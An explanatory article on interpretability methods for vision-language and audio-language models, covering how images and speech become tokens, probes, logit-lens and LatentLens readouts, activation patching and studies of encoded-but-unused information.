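# Interpretability methods across text, image and audio models

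## What are multimodal models made of, and what does interpretability measure in them?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model computes internally, by reading the numbers that pass through it or by changing them and seeing how the output changes. Researchers developed most of its methods on language models, which take in and produce text, but many current systems also take in images and sound. Each kind of input or output is called a modality. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, an audio-language model does the same with sound instead of images, and an omni model handles text, images, video and sound.

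This raises three questions. The first is whether methods built for text also work on images and audio. The second is what a set of tools would need to include to work on every modality. The third is whether such tools can reveal deception or other dangerous computation, for example in a model whose activations contain information about a camera image that contradicts its answer. The answers depend on how the models are built and what each method measures.

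### How a picture and a spoken question become vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. An image or a recording must therefore become a sequence of vectors of the same length before the language model can use it. In most systems, an encoder turns the image or sound into vectors, and a much smaller network, the projector, maps those vectors into the language model's input space.

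Take a photograph of a red bus and give it to LLaVA-1.5, an openly available VLM. The model works on a version of 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, cuts this into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, in 24 rows of 24, which gives the 576 visual tokens that *Visual Funnel* (2025) reports. A visual token is one projected vector standing for one patch of the image. According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the encoder has 24 layers, the projector two and the language model 32. The first LLaVA had an even simpler projector, a single matrix. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) gives it as

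H_v = W · Z_v

where Z_v stands for the encoder's vectors, W for the projector's learned weights and H_v for the visual tokens. Some of the 576 tokens lie over the bus, and others over the road and sky. They enter the same sequence as the words of the user's question and, in the description of *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), behave like additional context tokens.

Newer models have more complicated designs. In Qwen3-VL, a family of VLMs from Alibaba's Qwen team, the projector compresses each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one visual token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model also adds features from three depths of the encoder to the vectors in the first three layers of the language model. Training starts with the projector alone, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar data, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. Because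 the language model is still a text model at that stage, the projector has to learn to produce vectors it can use. This is a reason to expect text methods to carry over, but only a partial one, since the Qwen team then trained all the parts together on roughly two trillion more tokens.

Now suppose someone takes two seconds to ask aloud, "What colour is the bus?" The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes how an omni model processes the question. The system resamples the recording to 16,000 measurements a second, which gives 32,000 numbers. It converts these into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy in 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder of about 650 million parameters shortens the sequence eightfold and produces one vector for every 80 milliseconds, or 25 audio tokens for the whole question. (The successor model in the *Qwen3.5-Omni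 Technical Report* (2026) uses one token per 160 milliseconds.) The language model, called the Thinker, takes the audio and visual tokens together and writes "red". A smaller network, the Talker, produces the spoken answer.

Every text token comes from a fixed list, which has 151,643 regular entries in Qwen3-Omni, but a visual or audio token can be any point in the input space. It need not match any word, because eighty milliseconds of speech is usually shorter than a word and a patch of sky may have no single word that describes it.

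### Four designs, and models without encoders

In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) sort image-text models into three families. The simplest is paired embedding models such as CLIP, which have one encoder for images and one for text. Training pulls the vectors of a picture and its caption close together. CLAP does the same with sound clips and their descriptions. These models can search and classify, but they can't generate text.

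Encoder-plus-language-model systems, such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, write text, and most of the experiments on VLMs concern them. Omni models such as Qwen3-Omni extend this design with parallel encoders for vision and sound and, often, a module for speech. The remaining family in the survey is the diffusion image generator, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, while vectors from a text encoder guide the image towards the prompt. Because it outputs an image, it has no final word-prediction step that researchers could reuse.

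Some recent models drop the encoders. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes a model that projects image patches and raw audio straight into the language model. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, tested whether this model develops an encoder internally. They ran text, image and sound through the early layers separately, then joined them at a chosen layer and ran the remaining layers as usual. On 1,142 questions that require both the image and the sound, Gemma scored about 40%, its normal result, when they joined the streams by layer 12 of 48. When they joined them later, accuracy fell towards the 25% expected from guessing. The first dozen layers do much of what an encoder would do, so a method that expects word-like content in those layers may find little.

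### Methods that read

Interpretability methods work on activations, the vectors that a model computes at each layer and position. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) reports that in Gemma 4 12B, each audio token covers 40 milliseconds and has a vector of 3,840 numbers at each layer. One second of speech therefore yields 25 tokens and, across the model's 48 layers, 1,200 activations.

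In a transformer, the type of network behind these language models, the activations at one position form a running sum. This running vector is the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. *TriLens* (2026) writes the update, in slightly simplified form, as

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is the running vector after layer l. The term a(l) comes from attention, which moves information between positions, and m(l) comes from a small network that works on each position separately. At a visual token over the bus, for example, one layer might add information about colour and a later layer might add information about vehicles.

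A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. To test whether the colour of the bus is present at layer 10, a researcher collects layer-10 activations from many pictures of red and blue buses, trains the classifier on some of them and scores it on the rest. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard linear probe, which computes W · h + b for an activation h and picks the label with the highest score. Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful classifier could compute the answer itself. Even simple probes can rely on shortcuts, though. In pilot runs on diagrams of coloured nodes, some of the paper's probes reached near-perfect accuracy by outputting whatever colour the patch contained, without identifying the node in question. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without the target node.

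The logit lens needs no training. A language model ends by multiplying its last activation by a matrix, W_U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies this final step to an activation z from an earlier layer:

lens(z) = softmax(W_U · Norm(z))

where Norm is the model's own final normalisation, which rescales the vector. On a visual token, the result is a list of words for a patch of the image, such as "cat" or "bottle" in the example of *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026). *AudioLens* (2025) applies the same formula inside audio-language models.

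*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) explains that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers because activations there may lie in different subspaces from final ones. A variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked word.

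A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Unlike probes and lenses, it doesn't start from labels or words that someone already has. Each direction is a feature, which ideally stands for one concept. For example, an SAE might split the activation over the bus into features that researchers name "vehicle", "red" and "wet road" after looking at the inputs on which each feature is most active.

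A transcoder is also a sparse network, but it learns to imitate one layer's computation. Researchers can then link features across layers, for example from "red patch" and "bus" to the word "red" in the answer, and draw the links as an attribution graph. They hope to find a circuit, the subset of a model's parts that carries out a particular task. For the question about the bus, a circuit might include the parts that find the bus among the visual tokens and the parts that carry its colour to the position where the model produces the answer.

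### Methods that change something

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, use it in three runs. In the first, the model receives a recording and a question, such as the gender of the speaker, and the researchers note the probability of the correct answer. The second run replaces the recording with silence. The third keeps the silence but overwrites selected activations with those saved from the first run. They then compute a recovery rate:

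(P_patched − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

Suppose the probability of "female" is 0.9 with the recording, 0.5 with silence and 0.8 after the patch. The patch restores 0.3 of the 0.4 that the recording added, so the recovery rate is 0.75. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, copying activations from the intact run into the damaged one identifies those that are sufficient for the answer, while copying the other way identifies those that are necessary.

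Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations. In an image-generation example from Lin and colleagues, a vector for eye size enlarges a boy's eyes.

### Recoverable information and used information

A probe or a lens can show that an activation contains recoverable information, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested both properties in a 12-layer image model that they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. They took one picture with a square and a rectangle and another with the square alone, and copied the activation at the square's token from the first picture into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, even though the square was in both pictures. Probes could recover the count from such tokens only poorly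 in those layers. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying the activations had no effect on the answer.

Huang and Chang confirmed the pattern on 20 pairs of images. The evidence comes from one small network on toy pictures, so it shows that the two properties can occur separately but provides little evidence about how often they do.

Yoshida and colleagues studied a full VLM, Qwen3-VL 8B, which could name the shape of a node in a diagram. Probes could read the shape from the visual tokens at every depth of the language model. The researchers then replaced the activations where the probes succeeded with an uninformative average, and compared this with replacing the same number of activations at random positions. At the language model's input, the targeted replacement reduced accuracy by 52 points more than the random one. The difference was about 10 points at layer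 18 and zero at layer 35. Probes could still read the shape at layer 35, but the answer no longer depended on those activations, probably because the model had already moved the information to the words of the question.

The same model identified the direction of arrows correctly only 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, even though probes could decode the direction. This is weak evidence that the model encodes the direction but fails to use it in its answer, because Yoshida and colleagues count a probe as successful whenever it beats chance, and within the encoder the scores for arrows stayed close to chance. Their intervention doesn't settle the question either, because the model's accuracy was already near chance and had little room to fall. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) makes the more general point that a probe can use information that the model doesn't use successfully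 when it generates an answer.

Interventions are needed even when a model's architecture is known. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) studied VLMs that receive extra visual features through later inputs in addition to the main one. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, but only in the version sent to one of the inputs, and asked the model for the object's colour. In two Qwen3-VL models, recolouring at the main input changed 65–74% of the answers, and recolouring at the later inputs changed none. In DeepStack, the earlier model from which Qwen3-VL took the idea of extra inputs, recolouring at the later inputs changed 63% of the answers, and recolouring at the main input changed 5%.

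Decodability and use are sometimes correlated. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) compares related VLMs that produce intermediate "latent" vectors before answering. The better a probe could read the answer from the state just before the output, the more a model's performance fell when the experimenters cut or disturbed its latents, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.98 in absolute value. A probe might therefore give a quick first indication of use, at least within a family of models on which someone has already run both tests. Interventions also have weaknesses. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) cites work that questions how effective, faithful and selective they are. A large enough push on an activation can also change an answer by damaging the model in general, so Yoshida and colleagues needed the random positions for comparison.

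### The position in early 2025

In a February 2025 survey, Lin and colleagues held that interpretability methods for language models extend to multimodal ones "with moderate adjustments", particularly where researchers can treat visual and textual inputs alike. They made an exception for visual embeddings, the vectors that represent images, which they argued need dedicated methods to put them into terms people understand. They also reported that extracting circuits for specific tasks was still an open problem in multimodal models, that the available tools covered narrow areas, and that no common benchmark for interpretability existed.

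The survey's conclusions rest on images and text alone, because it covered no audio-language models. It mentions sound only in a passing reference to SAEs on Whisper, a speech recogniser. A year later, Chen and colleagues wrote that interpretability work on speech and audio still relied heavily on methods that observe activations without changing them.

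## Can an image's internal representation be read out as words?

A visual token need not match any vocabulary entry, as the previous section explained, and training never requires the model to predict a word at its position. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* points out that the training loss depends only on the words of the answer, and that the last-layer activation at a visual position is not used to predict any of them. The gradient for that activation, the signal that tells training how to adjust it, is therefore exactly zero. Activations in earlier layers receive a signal only indirectly, through attention from the text, which is weak for most visual tokens.

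Visual tokens, which represent patches of an image, are also more alike than language tokens are. *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs* (2026) measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average similarity between language tokens is 0.04, while the average between visual tokens is 0.38 when they leave the projector and enter the language model.

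Still, some match with words is plausible, because the projector could give the language model usable input by producing word-like vectors.

### Three readouts

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a general method for turning an activation into words. The method scores the activation at one visual token against a collection of reference vectors, each with a word or phrase attached, and returns the text attached to the highest-scoring vectors, usually five. The three readouts below differ mainly in where the reference vectors come from.

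EmbeddingLens uses the input embeddings, the vectors that the language model looks up when it reads text. For an activation h and the embedding e of a word, the score is the cosine similarity

(h · e) / (‖h‖ ‖e‖)

which ignores the lengths of the vectors. In an example from *LangBridge* (2025), patches of red apples lie close to "red" and "Apple", and one token lies close to "5", the number of apples in the picture. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, use the same method under the name EmbedLens. They wanted to know whether a visual token already carries a meaning when it enters the language model or acquires it there. Their test took photographs with labelled objects and checked whether each label appeared among the top five words. In shallow and middle layers, the input embeddings recovered more labels than the logit lens did, across several VLMs.

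The logit lens (formula in the previous section) scores an activation against the output matrix instead. Because that matrix is used to predict the next word, the result may be a continuation rather than a description. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, the logit lens returned "es" and "potato" for an image patch containing the written word "couch", which would complete it as "couches" or "couch potato". In late layers, it can also return just punctuation or function words. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports patches that decode to commas, "a" or "in" in layers 26 to 28. After the researchers removed a component that they attribute to general text structure, the readout gave words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

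LatentLens, from February 2026, compares a visual token with words in context. The researchers ran about three million short image descriptions through the language model and stored the activations of their words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples of each vocabulary entry per layer. They then compute the visual token's cosine similarity to all the stored activations and return the descriptions containing the words that match best. For example, a patch of a clock tower matches the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

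Context matters because a word has only one input embedding, whatever its meaning. "Stories" has the same embedding in a library catalogue and in "building with many stories", but its activations differ after a few layers. LatentLens can match a patch of a tall building to "stories" in the sense of floors. It can also match across layers, so a visual token at the input may resemble a word's activations at layer 8.

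### How many visual tokens are readable?

Krojer and colleagues built nine VLMs by pairing three language models with three image encoders: CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, which learned from images without text. They trained only the projector. For each model, layer and readout, they took 100 image patches and gave GPT-5 the image with the patch outlined, along with the readout's top five words. The patch's token counted as interpretable if at least one word fitted something in the patch, a related concept or something elsewhere in the image. They also added six publicly available VLMs. The averages below cover all 15 models, and the other columns cover the nine they built.

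| Readout | Average | With OLMo-7B | With Llama 3 8B | With Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | 32% | 34–62% | 20–50% | under 20% |
| Logit lens | 24% | under 25% in early layers, 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 | under 25% in early layers, much higher later only with CLIP | under 25% in early layers, much higher later with CLIP and DINOv2 |
| LatentLens | 68% | mostly 60–85%, about 53% in the last layer of some | mostly 60–85% | mostly 60–85% |

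The same activations score very differently under different readouts, so a low score under one is poor evidence that the information is missing. The test is lenient because it accepts words for things outside the patch, but most LatentLens matches (65–75%) were words for something visible in the patch itself. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84% of 1,020 cases.

Results on the six public models varied more. LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D and 78% on Molmo-72B, 55–62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 33–35% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In November 2026 the researchers traced the sharpest drops to an artefact in which a few stored word activations had become the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the image contained. Rescaling each dimension of the activations removed these "hub neighbours", and the three affected models then stayed at roughly 50–80%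 in all layers. The correction favours the method, but the artefact shows that a nearest-neighbour readout can return the same words for unrelated images and needs a check for that.

Words in context work much better than the input embeddings, apparently because visual tokens arrive in a form that text reaches only after some processing. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input were most similar to words at later layers, often 8 or 16, a pattern they call the Mid-Layer Leap. In their frozen models, text tokens changed quickly, and by layer 4 their similarity to their own input vectors had often fallen below 0.4, while for visual tokens it often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers. Fan and colleagues came to a similar view from the lengths of the visual tokens' vectors, which match those of the middle layers.

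This match with language depends on the training task. When Krojer and colleagues trained a projector only to say whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the picture, the interpretable share fell from 72% to 38%, and only a handful of generic words such as "upper" and "background" remained. Replacing the projector with a single matrix changed almost nothing. A new random seed also left the share unchanged, but on average it changed half of the top five words, usually to words close in meaning.

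Some visual tokens may carry no information about the image, so a meaningless readout from them may be correct. Fan and colleagues sorted the visual tokens that enter the language model into three groups. "Sink" tokens are nearly identical in every picture, and in LLaVA-1.5 they lie closest to word fragments such as "igh" and "jav". "Dead" tokens also lack content specific to the image and have little influence on the computation. Only the "alive" tokens, about 60% of the total, carry information about the picture. Removing the sinks from LLaVA-1.5 left its average benchmark score practically unchanged, at 52.8 against 52.7.

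### A plate, layer by layer

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) apply the logit lens to a photograph of a plate in LLaVA-1.6-7B. They pick five random visual tokens from the area of the plate and list the top word for each at every layer. The words are uninformative in the early layers, but from the middle layers onward they are "plate" and properties of the plate, "white" and "round". The depth varies between objects. For a hat and a bowl in other pictures, the object's name already appears in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appear later.

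These words come from the image alone. In most current VLMs, the image comes before the question and each position can receive information only from earlier positions, so the visual tokens are the same whatever the user asks.

A top word is a crude measure, because "white" might come second or third and still be clearly present. The researchers therefore use the whole ranking. For a visual token k and a vocabulary entry v,

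rank(k, v) = 1 + the number of entries that score higher than v at k

where the scores come from the logit lens. Rank 1 is the top word, and if two entries score higher than "white", its rank is 3. Their probe, VELens, then calculates what fraction of the competing words rank below the correct one. For the colour of the plate, the competitors are the ten other colours in the test. VELens averages this fraction over the tokens inside the object's outline, which gives one number per layer, and a simple classifier turns the numbers for all layers into a verdict on whether evidence for "white" is present.

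The comparison with rival colours improves detection considerably. The researchers report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. For colours in LLaVA, VELens reached 0.97, while a method that used only the probability of the correct word reached 0.79.

They then asked LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs and examined the wrong answers. They classed an error as a failure to use information that the model had encoded if the probes found both the object and its correct property. By this estimate, such failures make up 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

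The probes can be wrong, so the researchers also derived a lower bound. They added noise to the object, enough to weaken the visual evidence without changing the correct answer, and ran the probes again:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors without detected evidence) / (the same share after adding noise)

If the probes find no evidence in 15% of the errors, and in 60% of them once the object is noisy, the lower bound is 1 − 0.15/0.60, or 75%. The actual bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

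The bound depends on the assumption that when the model has failed to encode the property, the probes miss it at least as often as they do on the noisy images. This assumption could fail if the probes rely on associations. A banana's outline might raise the rank of "yellow" even in a model that has lost the colour, whereas noise would remove both the outline and the colour. The probes would then indicate that the model had encoded the colour when it had not, and the bound would be too high.

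An intervention gives some independent support. Increasing the attention from the text to the object's visual tokens in every layer corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference is in the predicted direction, but about three quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained. Information that a classifier can extract from the visual tokens may be in a form that the rest of the model can't easily use, as the experiments by Yoshida and colleagues also suggest. The study covers only properties of single objects, so its estimates may not apply to counting or to relations between objects.

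LatentLens has had less testing of this kind. Krojer and colleagues say they have not studied whether its descriptions affect what a model does. In early trials they set readable or unreadable visual tokens to zero and compared the effects on captions, but they left out the results because some of the language models behaved very strangely. They also found that readability doesn't track performance. The models with DINOv2 were about as readable as the others, but their captions scored 4.3–4.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6–7.1 for the others.

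### Position, colour and other things that words miss

A list of words favours properties that have names. Nouns made up 45–50% of the LatentLens matches. Colour words made up 5–6% in early layers and about 3% in late ones, and words for shape or texture stayed below 1%. The imbalance is partly due to the collection of descriptions, which mostly name objects. But no collection has a single word for a property such as "slightly left of centre, near the top".

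*Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) finds directions in image representations without using words. It uses independent component analysis (ICA), a statistical method that looks for directions along which the data vary as independently as possible. The researchers showed 740 photographs, without any text, to Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B and collected the activations of all the visual tokens at each layer. ICA then produced 740 axes per layer and gave every token a score on each axis. Only then did the researchers label each axis, by looking for what the image patches for its 100 highest-scoring tokens had in common.

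Some axes in Qwen3-VL picked out objects, such as broccoli or zebras. Others picked out positions, such as the upper left or lower right, whatever the image showed there. The researchers counted an axis as position-selective only if the locations of its top 100 tokens varied by less than the size of one patch. Position axes became much more common in Qwen's deeper layers, where object axes were relatively rare. In LLaVA and Gemma, position axes were less common and their share changed little with depth. Object axes became less common from the early to the middle layers in all three models, then more common again in the later layers of LLaVA and Gemma. For Qwen, the main trends held when the researchers changed the number of axes or the random seed.

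The evidence for colour is weaker. It consists of examples, such as two axes whose top patches are all black although they come from different objects, and the researchers didn't count the colour axes. They suggest that the method could also recover texture and the relative positions of objects, but they tested neither. A layer with fewer object axes hasn't necessarily lost information about objects, because the model may have spread that information over several directions. The researchers also didn't change any axis to see whether the model's answers changed, so the study doesn't show whether the model uses these axes.

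### Training the readout, or training the model

One remedy for a poor readout is to train it. The tuned lens, for example, learns corrections that are trained to make early activations give the same words as the last layer. When Krojer and colleagues tried it on four of their models, the interpretable share rose from 7.1% to 8.9% in one model and fell in the other three, in one case from 34.3% to 25.2%.

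He, Kim and Akata (2026) had more success in *VisLens*, which uses a small neural network as the correction. In photographs with small objects, they found the right word on the right patch for 56.7% of the objects by reading the visual tokens before the language model's first layer, compared with 58.2% at the model's own last layer. This type of correction learns to imitate the last layer, so it can't help where the last layer is unreadable. That may explain the worse results in the earlier test, where three of the four models had low logit-lens scores even in late layers.

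He and colleagues use the words to find the object that a question mentions, cut out that part of the picture and give it to the model as an extra image. On V*Bench, a test with tiny objects in large pictures, accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points in three VLMs, so the readout locates objects well enough to be useful. The gain doesn't show that the models relied on the same words before, because they now answer using a new, enlarged view.

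He and colleagues leave the VLM itself frozen. *Logit Lens Supervision* changes the model so that its patches become readable. Suppose the picture contains a cat, and let P be the set of visual tokens inside a box around it. The method adds this term to the ordinary training loss:

average over P of −log p("cat") + average over all other tokens of −log(1 − p("cat"))

Here p("cat") is the probability that the logit lens gives to "cat" at a token's last layer. For a token on the cat, the penalty is 2.3 if this probability is 0.1 and 0.1 if it is 0.9. For a token outside the box, the penalty grows as the probability rises. Training thus pushes the model towards a map in which "cat" has a high probability on the cat and a low probability elsewhere.

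The maps became much sharper. The average score inside an object's box, relative to the whole image, was about three times as high as with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers also turned the maps for Qwen2.5-VL-7B into object outlines, whose overlap with the true outlines on the RefCOCOg benchmark rose from 54.5% to 65.9%. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about which objects are present rose from 90.5% to 93.9%, and performance on general question answering hardly changed.

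Such a map probably no longer describes the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data didn't raise the ratio, so the sharpness comes from the added loss. The training also changed the language model's layers, so the maps describe the retrained model. A clear "cat" on the right patch is therefore not evidence that the original model represented the cat there.

Even for the new model, a good map may not explain an answer. The added loss acts on last-layer activations at visual positions, which no later step uses, so the model could in principle learn to produce the correct labels there but compute its answers another way. One result is weak evidence of some connection between the two. After training only on locating objects, the model scored 87.9% on the yes-or-no questions, compared with 86.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 86.8% before any fine-tuning. The gain over the original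 model is only about one point, and it is a gain in average accuracy, whereas an explanation has to hold for the individual answer. A direct test would change the activations of the cat's patches in an earlier layer and check whether the map and the answer change together.

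## Can a model's internal representation of sound be read out as words?

The words that the logit lens returns are harder to interpret for a recording than for a picture. If it returns "plate" for a patch of a photograph, the word usually comes from the model's own processing, because few photographs contain the written word. If it returns "plate" at a moment in a recording, the speaker may have said "plate", or the model may have predicted it as the likely next word or inferred it from the clatter of dishes. Only the inference from the clatter would give an observer much information that a transcript would not.

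### Speech recognisers and the Encoder Lens

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) studied two models that turn speech into text. OpenAI's Whisper has a 32-layer encoder that processes the sound and a 32-layer decoder that writes the transcript. Alibaba's audio-language model Qwen2-Audio passes the output of the same kind of encoder to a language model.

An encoder has no word-prediction step, so the logit lens doesn't apply to it directly. Glazer and colleagues instead built the Encoder Lens. It takes the activations from an intermediate encoder layer, skips the remaining encoder layers, applies the encoder's final normalisation and passes the result to the decoder, which writes a transcript as usual. They tried this on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese.

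Whisper's first 20 or so layers mostly gave empty strings or punctuation. Later layers sometimes gave fluent sentences that began like the recording but then diverged from it. For example, when one speaker said "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layer 27, many transcripts became repetitive, and only the last two layers produced correct text.

Qwen2-Audio transcribed well when its decoder received activations from the last five encoder layers. When the activations came from earlier layers, it wrote "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of the 400 files, whatever the language. The model probably memorised this sentence from a dataset of acted emotional speech in its training data. This is a serious problem for the method because the decoder was not trained on intermediate activations, so a fluent sentence may come from the decoder's training and reveal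 nothing about the encoder layer.

Probes avoid this problem, and two experiments have used them to study transcription errors. In the first, a probe of Whisper's decoder at the end of a transcript separated perfect transcripts from very bad ones with 93.4% accuracy on recordings of read books. Accuracy was 70.2% for Qwen2-Audio. The second examined Whisper's tendency to hallucinate coherent sentences for some recordings in which nobody speaks. Glazer and colleagues selected recordings that had caused such hallucinations and trained probes to distinguish them from real speech. The probes made no mistakes at decoder layers 10 to 28, so Whisper's activations distinguished speech from other sounds even when its transcript contained invented words. However, the speech and the other sounds came from different datasets, so the probes may have relied partly on differences in recording conditions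 or in the text Whisper had written.

Glazer and colleagues also changed activations. They synthesised 700 sentences in which an unexpected word sounds like a more plausible one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the plausible word in 153 cases. They then replaced the activations of one component at a time with activations from white noise. Noise in the encoder should make transcription less accurate, but it restored the word actually spoken in 130 of the 153 cases. They conclude that the encoder itself contains expectations about context, which can override the sound. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because replacing activations in the decoder also restored the spoken word in 126 of the same 153 cases. The researchers therefore seem to have counted an error as corrected if any of many replacements worked, and some of those corrections may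 be due to chance.

Their clearest causal result concerns Whisper's tendency to get stuck repeating a phrase. On 102 recordings that tend to trigger this, they patched in activations from clean speech. Patching cross-attention, the step in which the decoder draws on the encoded audio, stopped 76% of the repetitions when done at a single layer. Changing the decoder's other components had no measurable effect.

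### Emotion and gender, layer by layer

A transcript leaves out who is speaking and in what mood. *AudioLens* tracks such attributes in three audio-language models, using 500 recordings each for the speaker's gender, the language, the speaker's emotion and the animal making a sound. The prompt ends with words such as "The speaker's emotion is", and the researchers apply the logit lens at "is", where the model has to produce the answer next. Their information score for layer l is

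I(l) = share of recordings for which the correct label has the highest probability of all the labels

With five emotions, guessing gives 0.2. At the last layer, the score equals the model's accuracy. To summarise where an attribute emerges, the researchers average the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers with higher scores:

critical layer = Σ s(l) · l / Σ s(l), where s(l) = max(0, I(l) − 1.2/|Y|)

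Here |Y| is the number of labels. With two gender labels the threshold is 0.6, so a layer with a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.3 and a layer with a score of 0.55 gets no weight.

In Qwen2-Audio, whose language model has 32 layers, the critical layer was 24.4 for gender, 28.2 for animals, 28.6 for language and 29.9 for emotion. Gender had the earliest critical layer and emotion the latest in all three models. Qwen2-Audio also recognised emotion least accurately, at 64.4% compared with 86–90% for the other attributes.

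The label becomes readable as the next word at these depths, but the model may have represented the attribute much earlier. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* reports that probes on Gemma 4 12B, the encoder-free model from the first section, could recover the speaker's recorded sex almost equally well at any layer from 1 to 33. Information about individual speech sounds was easiest to recover around layers 8 to 12.

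*AudioLens* also compared recordings that a model classified correctly with recordings it misclassified. The score generally rose with depth for correct answers, while for wrong ones it peaked partway and then fell. Part of this contrast is guaranteed, because the score at the last layer must be 1 for the correct group and 0 for the other. The peak still shows that an intermediate layer ranked the right label first for some recordings that the model misclassified.

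The researchers used this to improve DeSTA2, which was poor at recognising animals. Across the three prompt formats, it averaged 18.7% accuracy on nine animals, where guessing gives 11%. They took the activation from the layer with the most information, scaled it and added it to the activation five layers later. At the best scale, this raised accuracy by 16.3% relative to the original. Using randomly chosen layers helped less.

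Other experiments measure how much information about a voice fails to reach the answer. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) tested five systems on two collections of emotional speech. The systems' answers were right 47.4% of the time, while linear probes on the activation that produced the answer reached 75.2%. Some of the gap came from a bias towards certain answers. Adjusting the scores to offset this bias improved accuracy for every system on both collections.

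Peng and Nuchged then looked at directions that carry information about emotion but don't directly affect the scores of the answer words. They replaced an activation's components along these directions with those from a recording of the same speaker saying the same sentence with a different emotion. The model's answer usually didn't change.

This doesn't mean that the models ignore emotion. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) took three models and switched off neurons they had selected for one emotion. This impaired recognition of that emotion much more than recognition of the others, and amplifying the neurons pushed answers towards that emotion.

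Text can still outweigh the voice in a model's answer. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) could decode the speaker's gender perfectly from layer 13 onward in Qwen2-Audio's encoder. But when accompanying text stated the wrong gender, the model's answer nearly always followed the text. They estimated that the text had about 18 times as much influence as the audio.

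### Transcripts that nobody asked for

*AudioLens* reads models' internal representations at the end of the prompt. Blocking that position from attending to the audio usually made the scores fall sharply, so the models were still drawing much of the information from the audio tokens when they answered. Reading the audio tokens is therefore the more direct test. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports an early attempt at this with SALMONN, an audio-language model. Across 1,000 clips, the logit lens gave the words of a clip's own label a higher average probability than the words of a random label.

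Much of what can be read out of a model's internal representation of speech is a transcript. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studied models trained on sequences that switch between speech and text mid-sentence. These models were not trained to transcribe and can answer speech with speech, but the logit lens mostly gave text in their middle layers.

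In the strongest model, the logit lens ranked 62% of spoken words among its top ten candidates, compared with 68% for a version of LatentLens and 88% for a trained probe. A word counted if it appeared in the top ten at any layer and any position while the speaker was saying it. This rule is generous, but control words of similar frequency did much worse under it. Recovery also depended on training, as the logit lens recovered at most about 6% of words from models that had not started from a text model or had not been trained on mixed sequences.

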